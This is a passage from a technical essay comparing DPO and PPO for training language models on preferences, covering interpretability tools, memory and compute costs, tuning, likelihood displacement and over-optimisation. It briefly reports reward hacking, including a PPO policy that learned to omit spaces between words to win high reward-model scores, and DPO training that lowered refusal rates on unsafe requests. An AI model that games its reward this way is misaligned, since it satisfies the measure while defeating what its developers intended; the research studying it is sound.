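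Experiments on a network's internals mostly use its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token has a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from activations. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, use probes to look for information about preferences. At every layer, they take the activation at the last token of the chosen answer and subtract the activation at the last token of the rejected one. They then train a probe to tell these differences from the same differences with their signs reversed, so guessing would be right half the time.

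High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations can predict the labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains why this is weaker evidence than it seems. Probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, so their accuracy needs a baseline. They may also memorise their training examples. To check for this, researchers can train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Linear probes tend to do better on this check than more flexible ones. A more basic problem is that the probe is not part of the model, so it can find information that the model never uses.

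A fall in probe accuracy after preference training is also hard to interpret. The network may have lost the information, moved it to another layer, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't capture. A probe trained on labellers' choices doesn't measure the policy's own preferences, because a model could represent which answer people like and still write the other one.

A probe looks for something the researcher has already chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest features that nobody thought to look for. It approximates each activation as

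activation ≈ baseline + sum of (feature strength × feature direction),

and its training penalises both errors in this reconstruction and the use of too many features at once. Sinha and colleagues use a dictionary of 4,096 features with about 64 active at a time. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to give it a name.

A feature's name may be less accurate than it looks. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. In a larger SAE, a single feature for "bank" may split into one for investment banks and another for river banks. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing a feature removes the concept, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. *Sparse Autoencoders for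 Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments in which SAEs got similar overall interpretability scores on trained and randomised networks. A good score therefore may not mean that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

SAEs are also unstable, which makes it harder to compare DPO with PPO. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, according to Barez and colleagues, although broader groups of related features are more consistent. Researchers who trained a separate SAE on each model could therefore find large differences even if the models had identical weights. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by applying an SAE trained on the original model to all its tuned versions, but that SAE may have no feature for something a model learned during tuning.

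### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) notes that separately trained models may represent the same thing in different directions. A crosscoder addresses this by learning one list of features from two models together. It takes both models' activations for the same token and converts them into a single set of feature strengths. It then reconstructs each model's activation separately, so every feature has a separate direction in each model.

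Sinha and colleagues compare the lengths of these two directions and the angle between them. If a feature's direction has length 1 in the original model and 3 in the tuned one, the tuned model's share of their combined length is 75%. A share near 100% suggests that the feature is new, and a share near 50% suggests that both models have it. If both have it but the angle is large, training has rotated the feature's direction.

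*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) recounts how researchers have used crosscoders to study instruction tuning, chat behaviour and rare behaviours. However, the pressure to use few features can make a shared feature appear to belong to only one model. Sinha and colleagues try to prevent this by forcing 6% of the features to be shared. Their categories also depend on where they draw the boundaries. A rotation is a geometric change, and its effect on behaviour is unknown until someone tests it. If the later layers have adjusted to the new direction, the model may behave exactly as before and be no harder to understand.

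### Testing causes

Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects the output. Researchers save activations from one run, insert them into another, and see how the output changes. The second run can use a different version of the model. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) uses patching to measure how much particular neurons contribute to DPO's effect, and reports that those most associated with toxicity account for only part of it. A probe could not have shown this, because it doesn't change what the model does.

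Patching can change a model's answer and still suggest the wrong mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which the patched direction has two components. One tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, while the other can change the output but is normally inactive. Patching passes the concept's signal to the inactive component, which changes the answer by a route the model did not use before. Researchers can also overlook a route the model does use, because removing it may have no visible effect if the network has a second route to the same answer.

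If researchers patch SAE features by replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, they also discard whatever the SAE failed to capture. That loss alone may change the output, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change in the features to the original activation.

Patching every connection in a large model would take too many runs. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, instead use edge attribution patching to compare models before and after training. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are its attention and feed-forward blocks, the two kinds of block that make up each layer. An edge is the contribution that one block's output makes to a later block's input. The estimated effect of removing an edge is

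change in loss ≈ −(gradient of the loss with respect to the later block's input) · (the earlier block's contribution),

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If the contribution were (2, −1) and the gradient (0.1, 0.3), the sum would be −0.1, so removing the edge should raise the loss by about 0.1. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all the edges.

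The formula assumes that the loss changes in a straight line as the contribution shrinks to zero, an assumption that is safest for small contributions. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore use edge attribution to select candidates for direct testing. The scores also depend on the choice of loss. Zhang and colleagues measure how well each model predicts its own answers to maths problems that both models solved, so their scores provide little evidence about preferences. Stronger or more numerous edges do not make a network easier to understand, since they may only give a researcher more connections to explain.

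## How much simpler and cheaper is DPO to run?

DPO's simplicity is easier to measure than its interpretability.

### Networks and memory

After SFT, RLHF with PPO takes two training runs. The first trains the reward model, and the second trains the policy and the value network together. DPO takes one run and trains only the policy.

PPO keeps four networks in memory during its second run because the frozen reward model and reference model have to process every new answer. DPO keeps two, the policy and the reference model.

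A network in training takes about eight times as much memory as a frozen one. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained theirs with an optimiser called AdamW in 16-bit mixed precision, which is a common choice. For each parameter, the usual implementation stores a 2-byte weight, a 2-byte gradient and three 4-byte numbers: a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that AdamW uses to scale its updates. The total is 16 bytes. A frozen network needs only the 2-byte weight. If every network has seven billion parameters, the totals are

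PPO: 2 × 7 × 16 + 2 × 7 × 2 = 252 gigabytes,

DPO: 7 × 16 + 7 × 2 = 126 gigabytes.

Neither figure includes activations, and PPO needs further memory to generate answers. Even without counting these, PPO would need at least four 80-gigabyte GPUs and DPO at least two.

DPO halves the memory only when all the networks are the same size. InstructGPT had a policy of 175 billion parameters, and a reward model and value network of 6 billion each. At those sizes, the same arithmetic gives about 3,260 gigabytes for PPO and 3,150 for DPO, a difference of 3%.

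A developer can also remove the reference model from memory during DPO. Neither the reference model nor the stored answers change, so the developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once, before training, and save them. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tülu 3* for a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. They also processed chosen and rejected answers separately, whereas the standard DPO program joins them into one batch of double the size. Both changes saved memory and left the training loss almost the same. With the saved log-probabilities, the seven-billion-parameter example needs 112 gigabytes.

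PPO can't use this shortcut, because the policy generates the answers during training. Developers can move the frozen networks to the computer's ordinary memory instead, as Huang and colleagues did when they ran PPO on a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

### Training time

The difference in time is larger than the difference in memory. In a comparison that used the same prompts for both methods, Lambert and colleagues report that PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (groups of linked GPUs) and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many node-hours. The 28 hours don't include the separate run needed to train the reward model. The ratio also depends on how long the developer runs PPO, which generated 300,000 answers in this case.

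*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives training times for a model with 13 billion parameters and about 60,000 preference pairs. PPO took three days on a 256-size pod of TPUs, Google's AI processors, and its reward model took roughly another ten hours. DPO took nine hours. PPO and its reward model therefore took about nine times as long, but the researchers used pods of two sizes and don't specify which one ran DPO. If it was the smaller one, PPO used up to 18 times as much computing. DPO also went through the data three times in its nine hours, while PPO went through the prompts once. The researchers reported these times as a record of the resources they used and did not set out to compare how much computing each method needs.

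PPO takes longer mainly because it generates text during training. A model has to run 500 times in succession to write a 500-token answer, since each token depends on the ones before it. It runs only once to compute the probability of a stored 500-token answer, because all the tokens are already known. Ivison and colleagues found that generation took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

Generating answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut a PPO run from 60 hours to 12. But the policy took several update steps on each batch, so by the later steps it was training on answers from a slightly older version of itself. Its average score across 11 benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 with the same preference data, so the faster PPO run was only 0.1 points ahead and still needed a reward model.

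### Getting PPO to work

PPO also takes more engineering. Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts because researchers outside the company had struggled to match its RLHF results. They list 25 implementation details, some of which are easy to overlook and can ruin a training run if missed.

Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, can cause problems for PPO. PPO divides each token's probability under the updated policy by its probability when the token was generated, and limits the update by clipping this ratio if it is too far from 1. With dropout on, the ratio can differ from 1 before any weight has changed. Lambert and colleagues warn that PPO might then clip every ratio and learn nothing.

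Another concerns the token that marks the end of an answer. The reward model learns to give a score only at that token, so its score for an unfinished answer is meaningless. Huang and colleagues replace that score with a fixed −1, which also encourages the policy to finish within the length limit. Ivison and colleagues use −10.

Even a careful implementation can fail without any sign of trouble in the reward. Huang and colleagues' best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-3.5. But two of their runs with a one-billion-parameter model won less than 20% of the time, even though they had scored higher on the RLHF objective. The policy had learned to leave out the spaces between words, which the reward model scored highly.

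PPO implementations also differ from one another. Ivison and colleagues compared their own program with four other open ones on eight design choices, such as whether to rescale the rewards and how to initialise the value network. Only one choice, normalising the advantages, was the same in all five programs. An advantage is how far the reward exceeds the value network's estimate, and normalising rescales the advantages within each batch so that they average zero and have a standard spread.

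That choice can determine whether PPO helps at all. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model on APPS, a set of programming problems, and measured how often at least one of five attempts was correct. The SFT model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems, and basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages raised it to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4%. On a dialogue task, basic PPO already did well and the same three changes made little difference. A developer could therefore get PPO working on one task and see it fail on another.

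The list of 25 details makes PPO look a little worse than it is. Only six are listed under PPO. Ten concern the reward model, and most of the others cover data preparation and SFT, which a DPO developer has to get right too. For example, using one token both to end answers and to pad short ones may produce a model that doesn't stop when its answer is complete, whatever the training method. Huang and colleagues also used a single learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO, without searching for the best value at each stage. PPO is easier to repeat once someone has published a working recipe, and DPO has its own settings to tune.

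### What the extra cost buys

Ivison and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of quality. They took Tülu 2, an SFT model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets. Both methods had the same labelled pairs. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, and the difference was statistically significant, but it varied a good deal by skill. The last column here is a count from their results:

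| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO (points) | Datasets on which PPO scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | 5 of 5 |
| Safety | +2.3 | 2 of 5 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | 3 of 5 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | 3 of 5 |
| Factuality | −0.1 | 1 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | 1 of 5 |

Only the gain in coding was consistent. The average gain in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, which consists of votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website. Those users seem to have preferred more toxic answers, and DPO's safety score fell to 67 while PPO's fell only to 79. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

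PPO's overall lead of 0.7 is also close to the variation between similar runs. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 for PPO in their main comparison, but 61.7 in their batch-size test for what they describe as the same set-up. PPO's advantage is probably real, since it beat DPO on all five datasets, but the choice of data mattered far more. When they trained the same model with DPO on each of 14 datasets, its average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

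PPO has some advantages that a comparison on equal data leaves out. A developer can use a reward model larger than the policy, and can train on prompts without labelled answers. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 53% to 58%. Using training prompts from GSM8K as well raised it to 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. However, the larger reward model raised the overall average by only 0.6 points, and a more mixed set of prompts didn't improve that average.

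Xu and colleagues found a larger advantage for PPO. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than DPO's 42% of the time, worse 30% of the time and tied the rest. On a dataset about safety, both methods made a seven-billion-parameter model refuse or answer safely over 95% of the time, but PPO's answers were more helpful. When the SFT model had not first been trained on similar text, DPO's safety rate was only 55%, against 99.5% for PPO from the same starting model.

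Their most striking result comes from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2% and DPO none. This is weak evidence about reward models, since PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases. It may also understate what DPO can do, because the DPO model produced many meaningless snippets of code, which suggests that its training had broken down. On APPS, an iterative version of DPO that trained on the model's own answers still did worse than SFT, so DPO's difficulty with code was not limited to one failed run. PPO had a clear advantage over SFT on APPS with a 34-billion-parameter model, but none with a seven-billion-parameter model.

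In the comparison by Lambert and colleagues, PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. They tried several settings for PPO but trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and they say that more effort might well have improved the result. They stopped because each new attempt with a reward model and PPO cost more than another attempt with DPO. This is a practical advantage for DPO, because a developer with a fixed budget can try many more datasets and settings. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the dataset made more difference than the algorithm.

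Together, the three studies favour PPO for code and for cases where the stored answers are very different from the model's own. For general conversation, they show at most a small advantage for PPO, which a developer can lose by neglecting the reward model or speeding up generation.

### Costs when developers use both

These comparisons date from 2024 and treat DPO and reinforcement learning as alternatives. Several open projects now use them in sequence. Lambert and colleagues trained the final Tülu 3 models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the reinforcement-learning loop but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, which in Tülu 3 gives 10 points for a pass and none for a fail.

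For the eight-billion-parameter model, DPO took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs and RLVR took 65, although the researchers kept a checkpoint from before the RLVR run ended. RLVR raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6, but the average across all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The value network worked best when it started as a copy of a reward model, but adding the reward model's scores to the checker's output made the results worse.

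*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence for a later family of models from the same institute. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 H100 GPUs, of which post-training (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) took about nine. The nine days included running each stage several times with different settings.

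Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy that went into these models. For the 32-billion-parameter version that answers without lengthy reasoning, the final post-training runs used 5,659 kilowatt-hours. RLVR used 4,343 of these (77%), and instruction SFT and DPO together used the other 23%. The reasoning version used 98,464 kilowatt-hours for DPO and RLVR, 87% of it to generate text. Its answers during training averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting for these answers.

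These figures confirm that generation is what makes reinforcement learning expensive, even without a reward model or human labels. But according to Morrison and colleagues, RLVR improved on the DPO stage by 8 to 13 points in following instructions and by 5 or 6 in complex reasoning, so the figures don't show that the money would be better spent on more DPO.

DPO saves little energy compared with what it takes to train a base model. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 1.5 million kilowatt-hours, and all the final post-training of the version without lengthy reasoning added less than 0.4% to that. The difference between DPO and PPO would matter little at that scale to a company that trains its own base model. But a university group that starts from a downloaded model pays only for post-training, so the difference may determine whether it can do the work at all.

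Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took up 97.1% of the computing for DPO, and between 91% and 93% for reinforcement learning. For each GPU-hour in a final DPO run, the developers had used about 33 on earlier work, compared with 10 to 13 for reinforcement learning. A single DPO run takes little computing, but developers respond by doing more runs, so comparing single runs overstates how much computing DPO saves over a whole project.

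### Simpler reinforcement learning and leaner preference training

Since 2023, researchers have removed further parts from both pipelines. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a form of reinforcement learning without a value network. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and the training program scores them all. The average score of the group replaces the value network's estimate:

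advantage of an answer = (its reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem, and two are correct and earn a reward of 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, used groups of eight to train Olmo 3 7B after SFT and DPO.

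Other researchers have simplified DPO. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, has no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen answer to win by a margin γ:

loss = −log σ(β × average for chosen − β × average for rejected − γ).

If the averages are −1.0 and −1.1, β is 10 and γ is 3, the chosen answer leads by one point, which is less than γ, so the loss is still 2.13. Dividing by length stops a long answer from scoring badly just because it contains more tokens. But without a reference model, the loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and the developer must set γ as well as β.

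SimPO saves resources over standard DPO but scored lower in early tests for Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues started from an SFT model with an average score of 55.7. Training it with SimPO gave 51.8 and 52.9, while standard DPO gave 55.2. The best score, 57.3, came from a version of DPO that keeps the reference model but divides by length as SimPO does. However, they tried only two settings for SimPO and more for this version, which they chose.

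ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne in 2024, also works without a reference model and merges SFT with preference training, so a developer can start from a base model and do both in one run. Its loss adds an ordinary SFT term, which makes the chosen answer more probable, to a term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the answer's average probability per token.

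KTO, from Ethayarajh and colleagues in the same year, keeps the reference model but doesn't need pairs of answers. Each example is a single answer labelled good or bad, such as by a user's thumbs up or down. Training pushes the implicit reward of good answers above a baseline and that of bad answers below it. The program estimates the baseline from how far the policy has currently drifted from the reference model. Single labelled answers are easier to collect than pairs, but KTO needs about as much memory as DPO.

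With seven-billion-parameter networks and the same byte counts as before, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 140 GB |
| GRPO with an automatic checker | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| DPO or KTO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
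| DPO with saved log-probabilities | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| SimPO or ORPO | Policy | None | 112 GB |

By this count, GRPO needs no more memory than standard DPO when it uses an automatic checker, and only 11% more when it uses a reward model. GRPO is still slower, because it has to generate every answer it learns from and needs several for each prompt. Ettinger and colleagues report that their software improvements made reinforcement learning four times as fast, partly by letting generation and training run at the same time. This overlap brings back the problem of learning from an out-of-date policy's answers and gives the developer another system to maintain.

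## What work remains once the reward model is gone?

A developer who uses DPO has no reward model to train, but still has to supply the preference pairs, choose the settings, and check whether training improved the policy.

### Tuning the settings

The DPO paper claimed that the method needs almost no tuning. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence on this so far in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT and then DPO on preference pairs released with Olmo 3.

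They varied β and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. They tried the same nine combinations on every model, using learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths and β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Extra combinations for the Qwen3 models brought the total to 70 runs. Seven benchmarks tested specific skills such as maths and common sense, and four chat benchmarks used a language model to judge the answers.

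With the four-billion-parameter Qwen3, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model should win 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. If the 176-point gain came from the best setting, the model with the worst one scored about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it two times in three.

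The best learning rate also depended on the size of the model. On all the benchmarks combined, it was 8 millionths for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.4 millionths for the 14-billion-parameter one. The best β was 0.01 at every size, a tenth of the DPO paper's default. This was the lowest value tested, so the true optimum may be lower.

Developers would save a lot of computing if they could tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. Mahadik and colleagues measured the performance lost by reusing settings as regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the comparison and 1 for the worst. The best of the nine shared settings at 1.7 billion parameters had a regret of 0.997 at 4 billion, so it did almost as badly as the worst setting. A larger jump, from 0.6 to 8 billion, gave a regret of only 0.287. Settings did not transfer well between model families of similar size either.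 The nine settings' rankings on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models had a correlation of −0.40, so settings that worked well on one tended to work badly on the other.

They then kept the Qwen3 SFT models and replaced the Olmo 3 pairs with UltraFeedback, another common preference dataset. The best of the nine settings, with learning rates in millionths, changed as follows:

| Qwen3 size | Best on Olmo 3 pairs | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret when the Olmo 3 choice is reused on UltraFeedback |
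|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 2, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst on the other. Dataset size may partly explain this. One pass through UltraFeedback took 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for the Olmo 3 pairs, and a shorter run may need larger steps.

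The best setting can depend on the benchmark, even for one model and one dataset. An eight-billion-parameter model did best on the chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, but on the fixed benchmarks with 4 × 10⁻⁶. A developer therefore has to decide what the model is for before tuning it.

Short trial runs reduce the compute needed to search for good settings. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings on all benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. At four billion parameters, a developer who picked the top-ranked setting at that point would have found the best one. The 15 full runs with the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 took 1,578 GPU-hours, or about 105 each, and evaluating them took another 500.

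For the models that Mahadik and colleagues tested, the claim that DPO needs almost no tuning doesn't hold. But they didn't train any models with PPO, so their results don't show that DPO needs more tuning than PPO. PPO also has a learning rate and a β, as well as settings for the reward model and the value network. It can damage a model too, as it did in the programming tests by Xu and colleagues. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

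### Checking whether training worked

In most supervised learning, a developer can set aside some examples and choose the settings that give the lowest loss on them. This works poorly for DPO. Mahadik and colleagues held back 1,300 preference pairs and compared each run's loss on them with its benchmark scores. The rank correlation between low loss and good results was 0.10 for the fixed benchmarks and 0.18 for chat, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the run with the lowest loss was the worst at chat.

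The loss is an unreliable guide to quality partly because it depends on β. Suppose the log of the probability ratio between policy and reference model is 5 higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. The same policy then has a loss of 0.67 if β is 0.01 and 0.60 if β is 0.04. But β can't be the full explanation. When Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same β, the correlation between loss and overall quality still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the size of the model.

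Developers also monitor accuracy, which is how often the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. In the same experiments, accuracy on the training pairs tracked quality almost perfectly for the two smallest Qwen3 models and hardly at all for the others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) had already found little or no relationship between a DPO model's accuracy on preference pairs and the quality of its summaries.

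Developers therefore have to generate answers with each candidate model and get people or a judge model to compare them. Developers also have to check the judges. Mahadik and colleagues used two, which ranked the settings very similarly for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98) but disagreed for the smallest model (−0.27). DPO leaves text generation and scoring out of training, but developers still need both to evaluate the result. PPO requires the same evaluation because its reward can also rise while the answers get worse, as with the policy that learned to leave out spaces.

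### When chosen answers lose probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which chosen answers lose probability during training. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

Each run of their simplest experiment used a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Given this setup, the drop cannot be due to conflicts between training examples or the length of the answers.

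Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a language model scores tokens. The model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the model's current internal vector. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common, including whatever marks both as negative answers.

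Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −0.5) for "Yes". The difference between the first two is (0, −1). Moving the internal vector four units in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 4 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" started with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, they now have about 0.52, 0.001 and 0.48. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51 because "No" has gone from 8 times to over 400 times as likely as "Never", even though the model now answers "Yes" almost half the time.

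For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the internal vectors that the model computes while reading each answer:

score = (sum of chosen vectors) · (sum of rejected vectors) − (length of the sum of chosen vectors)².

If the chosen answer's sum is (3, 1) and the rejected answer's is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If the rejected answer's sum is (−1, 2) instead, the score is −1 − 10 = −11. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly and that training on the pair is likely to lower the chosen answer's probability. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, groups with higher scores always led to more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a more obvious measure of similarity, did not predict displacement.

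Displacement made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even though they were being trained to refuse them. Each model generated two answers to each request, and a judge identified the refusals. Where both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one. The models were already fairly safe, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing.

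Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss, to keep the probability of the chosen answers from dropping, also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Both remedies give the developer another setting to choose.

Falling probabilities are not always a warning sign, however. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen answers first, so it already gives them high probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues point out in their study of direct methods that the average implicit reward of the chosen answers is then roughly

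−KL(reference ‖ policy),

which cannot be positive and has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their experiments, the quality of summaries at first improved as the chosen answers lost probability and got worse only later. Razin and colleagues likewise think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. A developer can't tell which kind it is from the probability of the chosen answers alone, and has to read what the model now writes.

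### What a low loss guarantees

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove a more general limit on what a developer can infer from the loss. A network whose loss is close to the lowest it can achieve need not rank most pairs correctly if, for some pairs, it can only give the two answers almost identical scores.

Their proof uses one such pair. Suppose that, whatever its weights, the network's rewards for two near-identical answers differ by at most 0.01. The lowest possible loss is then 0.688, reached when the chosen answer's reward is 0.01 higher than the other's. If it is 0.01 lower instead, the network ranks the pair incorrectly, but the loss is 0.698, only 0.01 above the minimum. Making the answers more alike can make this difference in loss arbitrarily small.

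Mohri and Zhong also write that the error can remain high when the loss itself goes to zero, but this claim is too strong. A wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so if the average loss is 0.07, the network can rank at most about 10% of the pairs wrongly. At an average loss of 0.5, however, up to 72% could be ranked wrongly.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the more reassuring classical result that minimising the logistic loss leads to the best possible ranking if the predictor can take any form. The two results are compatible because Mohri and Zhong's counterexample depends on a network that cannot separate certain answers. Their theorem also applies to standalone reward models, which developers train with the same loss, so it gives no reason to return to PPO.

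To fix this, Mohri and Zhong require a margin between the two rewards, with a smaller margin for answers that mean nearly the same thing. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tested how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. On the 20% of pairs that were hardest to distinguish, accuracy was 59% with DPO, 65% with SimPO, which uses a fixed margin, and 70% with the adjustable margin. On clearly different answers, accuracy rose only from 76.6% with DPO to 79.0%. The method loses some of DPO's simplicity because it needs another model to measure how far apart two answers are in meaning.

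### Over-optimisation and longer answers

In RLHF, a policy can exploit errors in the reward model and earn high scores for poor answers, which researchers call reward hacking. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but that may not make it immune.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the problem in RLHF by using one reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model on its labels and optimised policies against the second model, so they could measure how the score from the first one changed. Rafailov and colleagues took over one of the resulting formulas for their study of direct methods:

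gain in quality = d × (a − b × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model and a and b are constants fitted to the results. If a is 2 and b is 1, quality is highest at a KL of about 7, and by about 55 the gain has disappeared.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. With all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. When β let the policies move far, they often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

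The formula from RLHF fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic curve in d was about as good, so the shared shape is better established than the exact formula. The one-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two answers rather than continually widening it, was less prone to deterioration than DPO.

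Longer answers are one symptom. Labellers often prefer them, and Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and colleagues in which DPO-trained models wrote longer and longer answers after their quality had stopped improving. To see how far length explained the implicit reward, they fitted

log(policy probability / reference probability) = c × answer length + error

to answers the models had generated, with c as a fitted constant. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when β kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move, learns simple features first. Correcting the loss for length did not stop over-optimisation, so the models must also have been exploiting something else.

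Correcting one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a separate reward model. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither happened without the penalty. The paper extends the argument in theory to DPO's implicit reward, but this experiment shows the effect only for reinforcement learning.

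DPO removes one route to reward hacking, because the policy does not generate new answers during training and learn to favour those that a faulty reward model overrates. But it can still learn a bias from the preference pairs and exaggerate it, and it can reduce the loss by shifting probability to answers outside those pairs. Rafailov and colleagues did not train PPO on the same data, so their experiments don't show which method over-optimises more.

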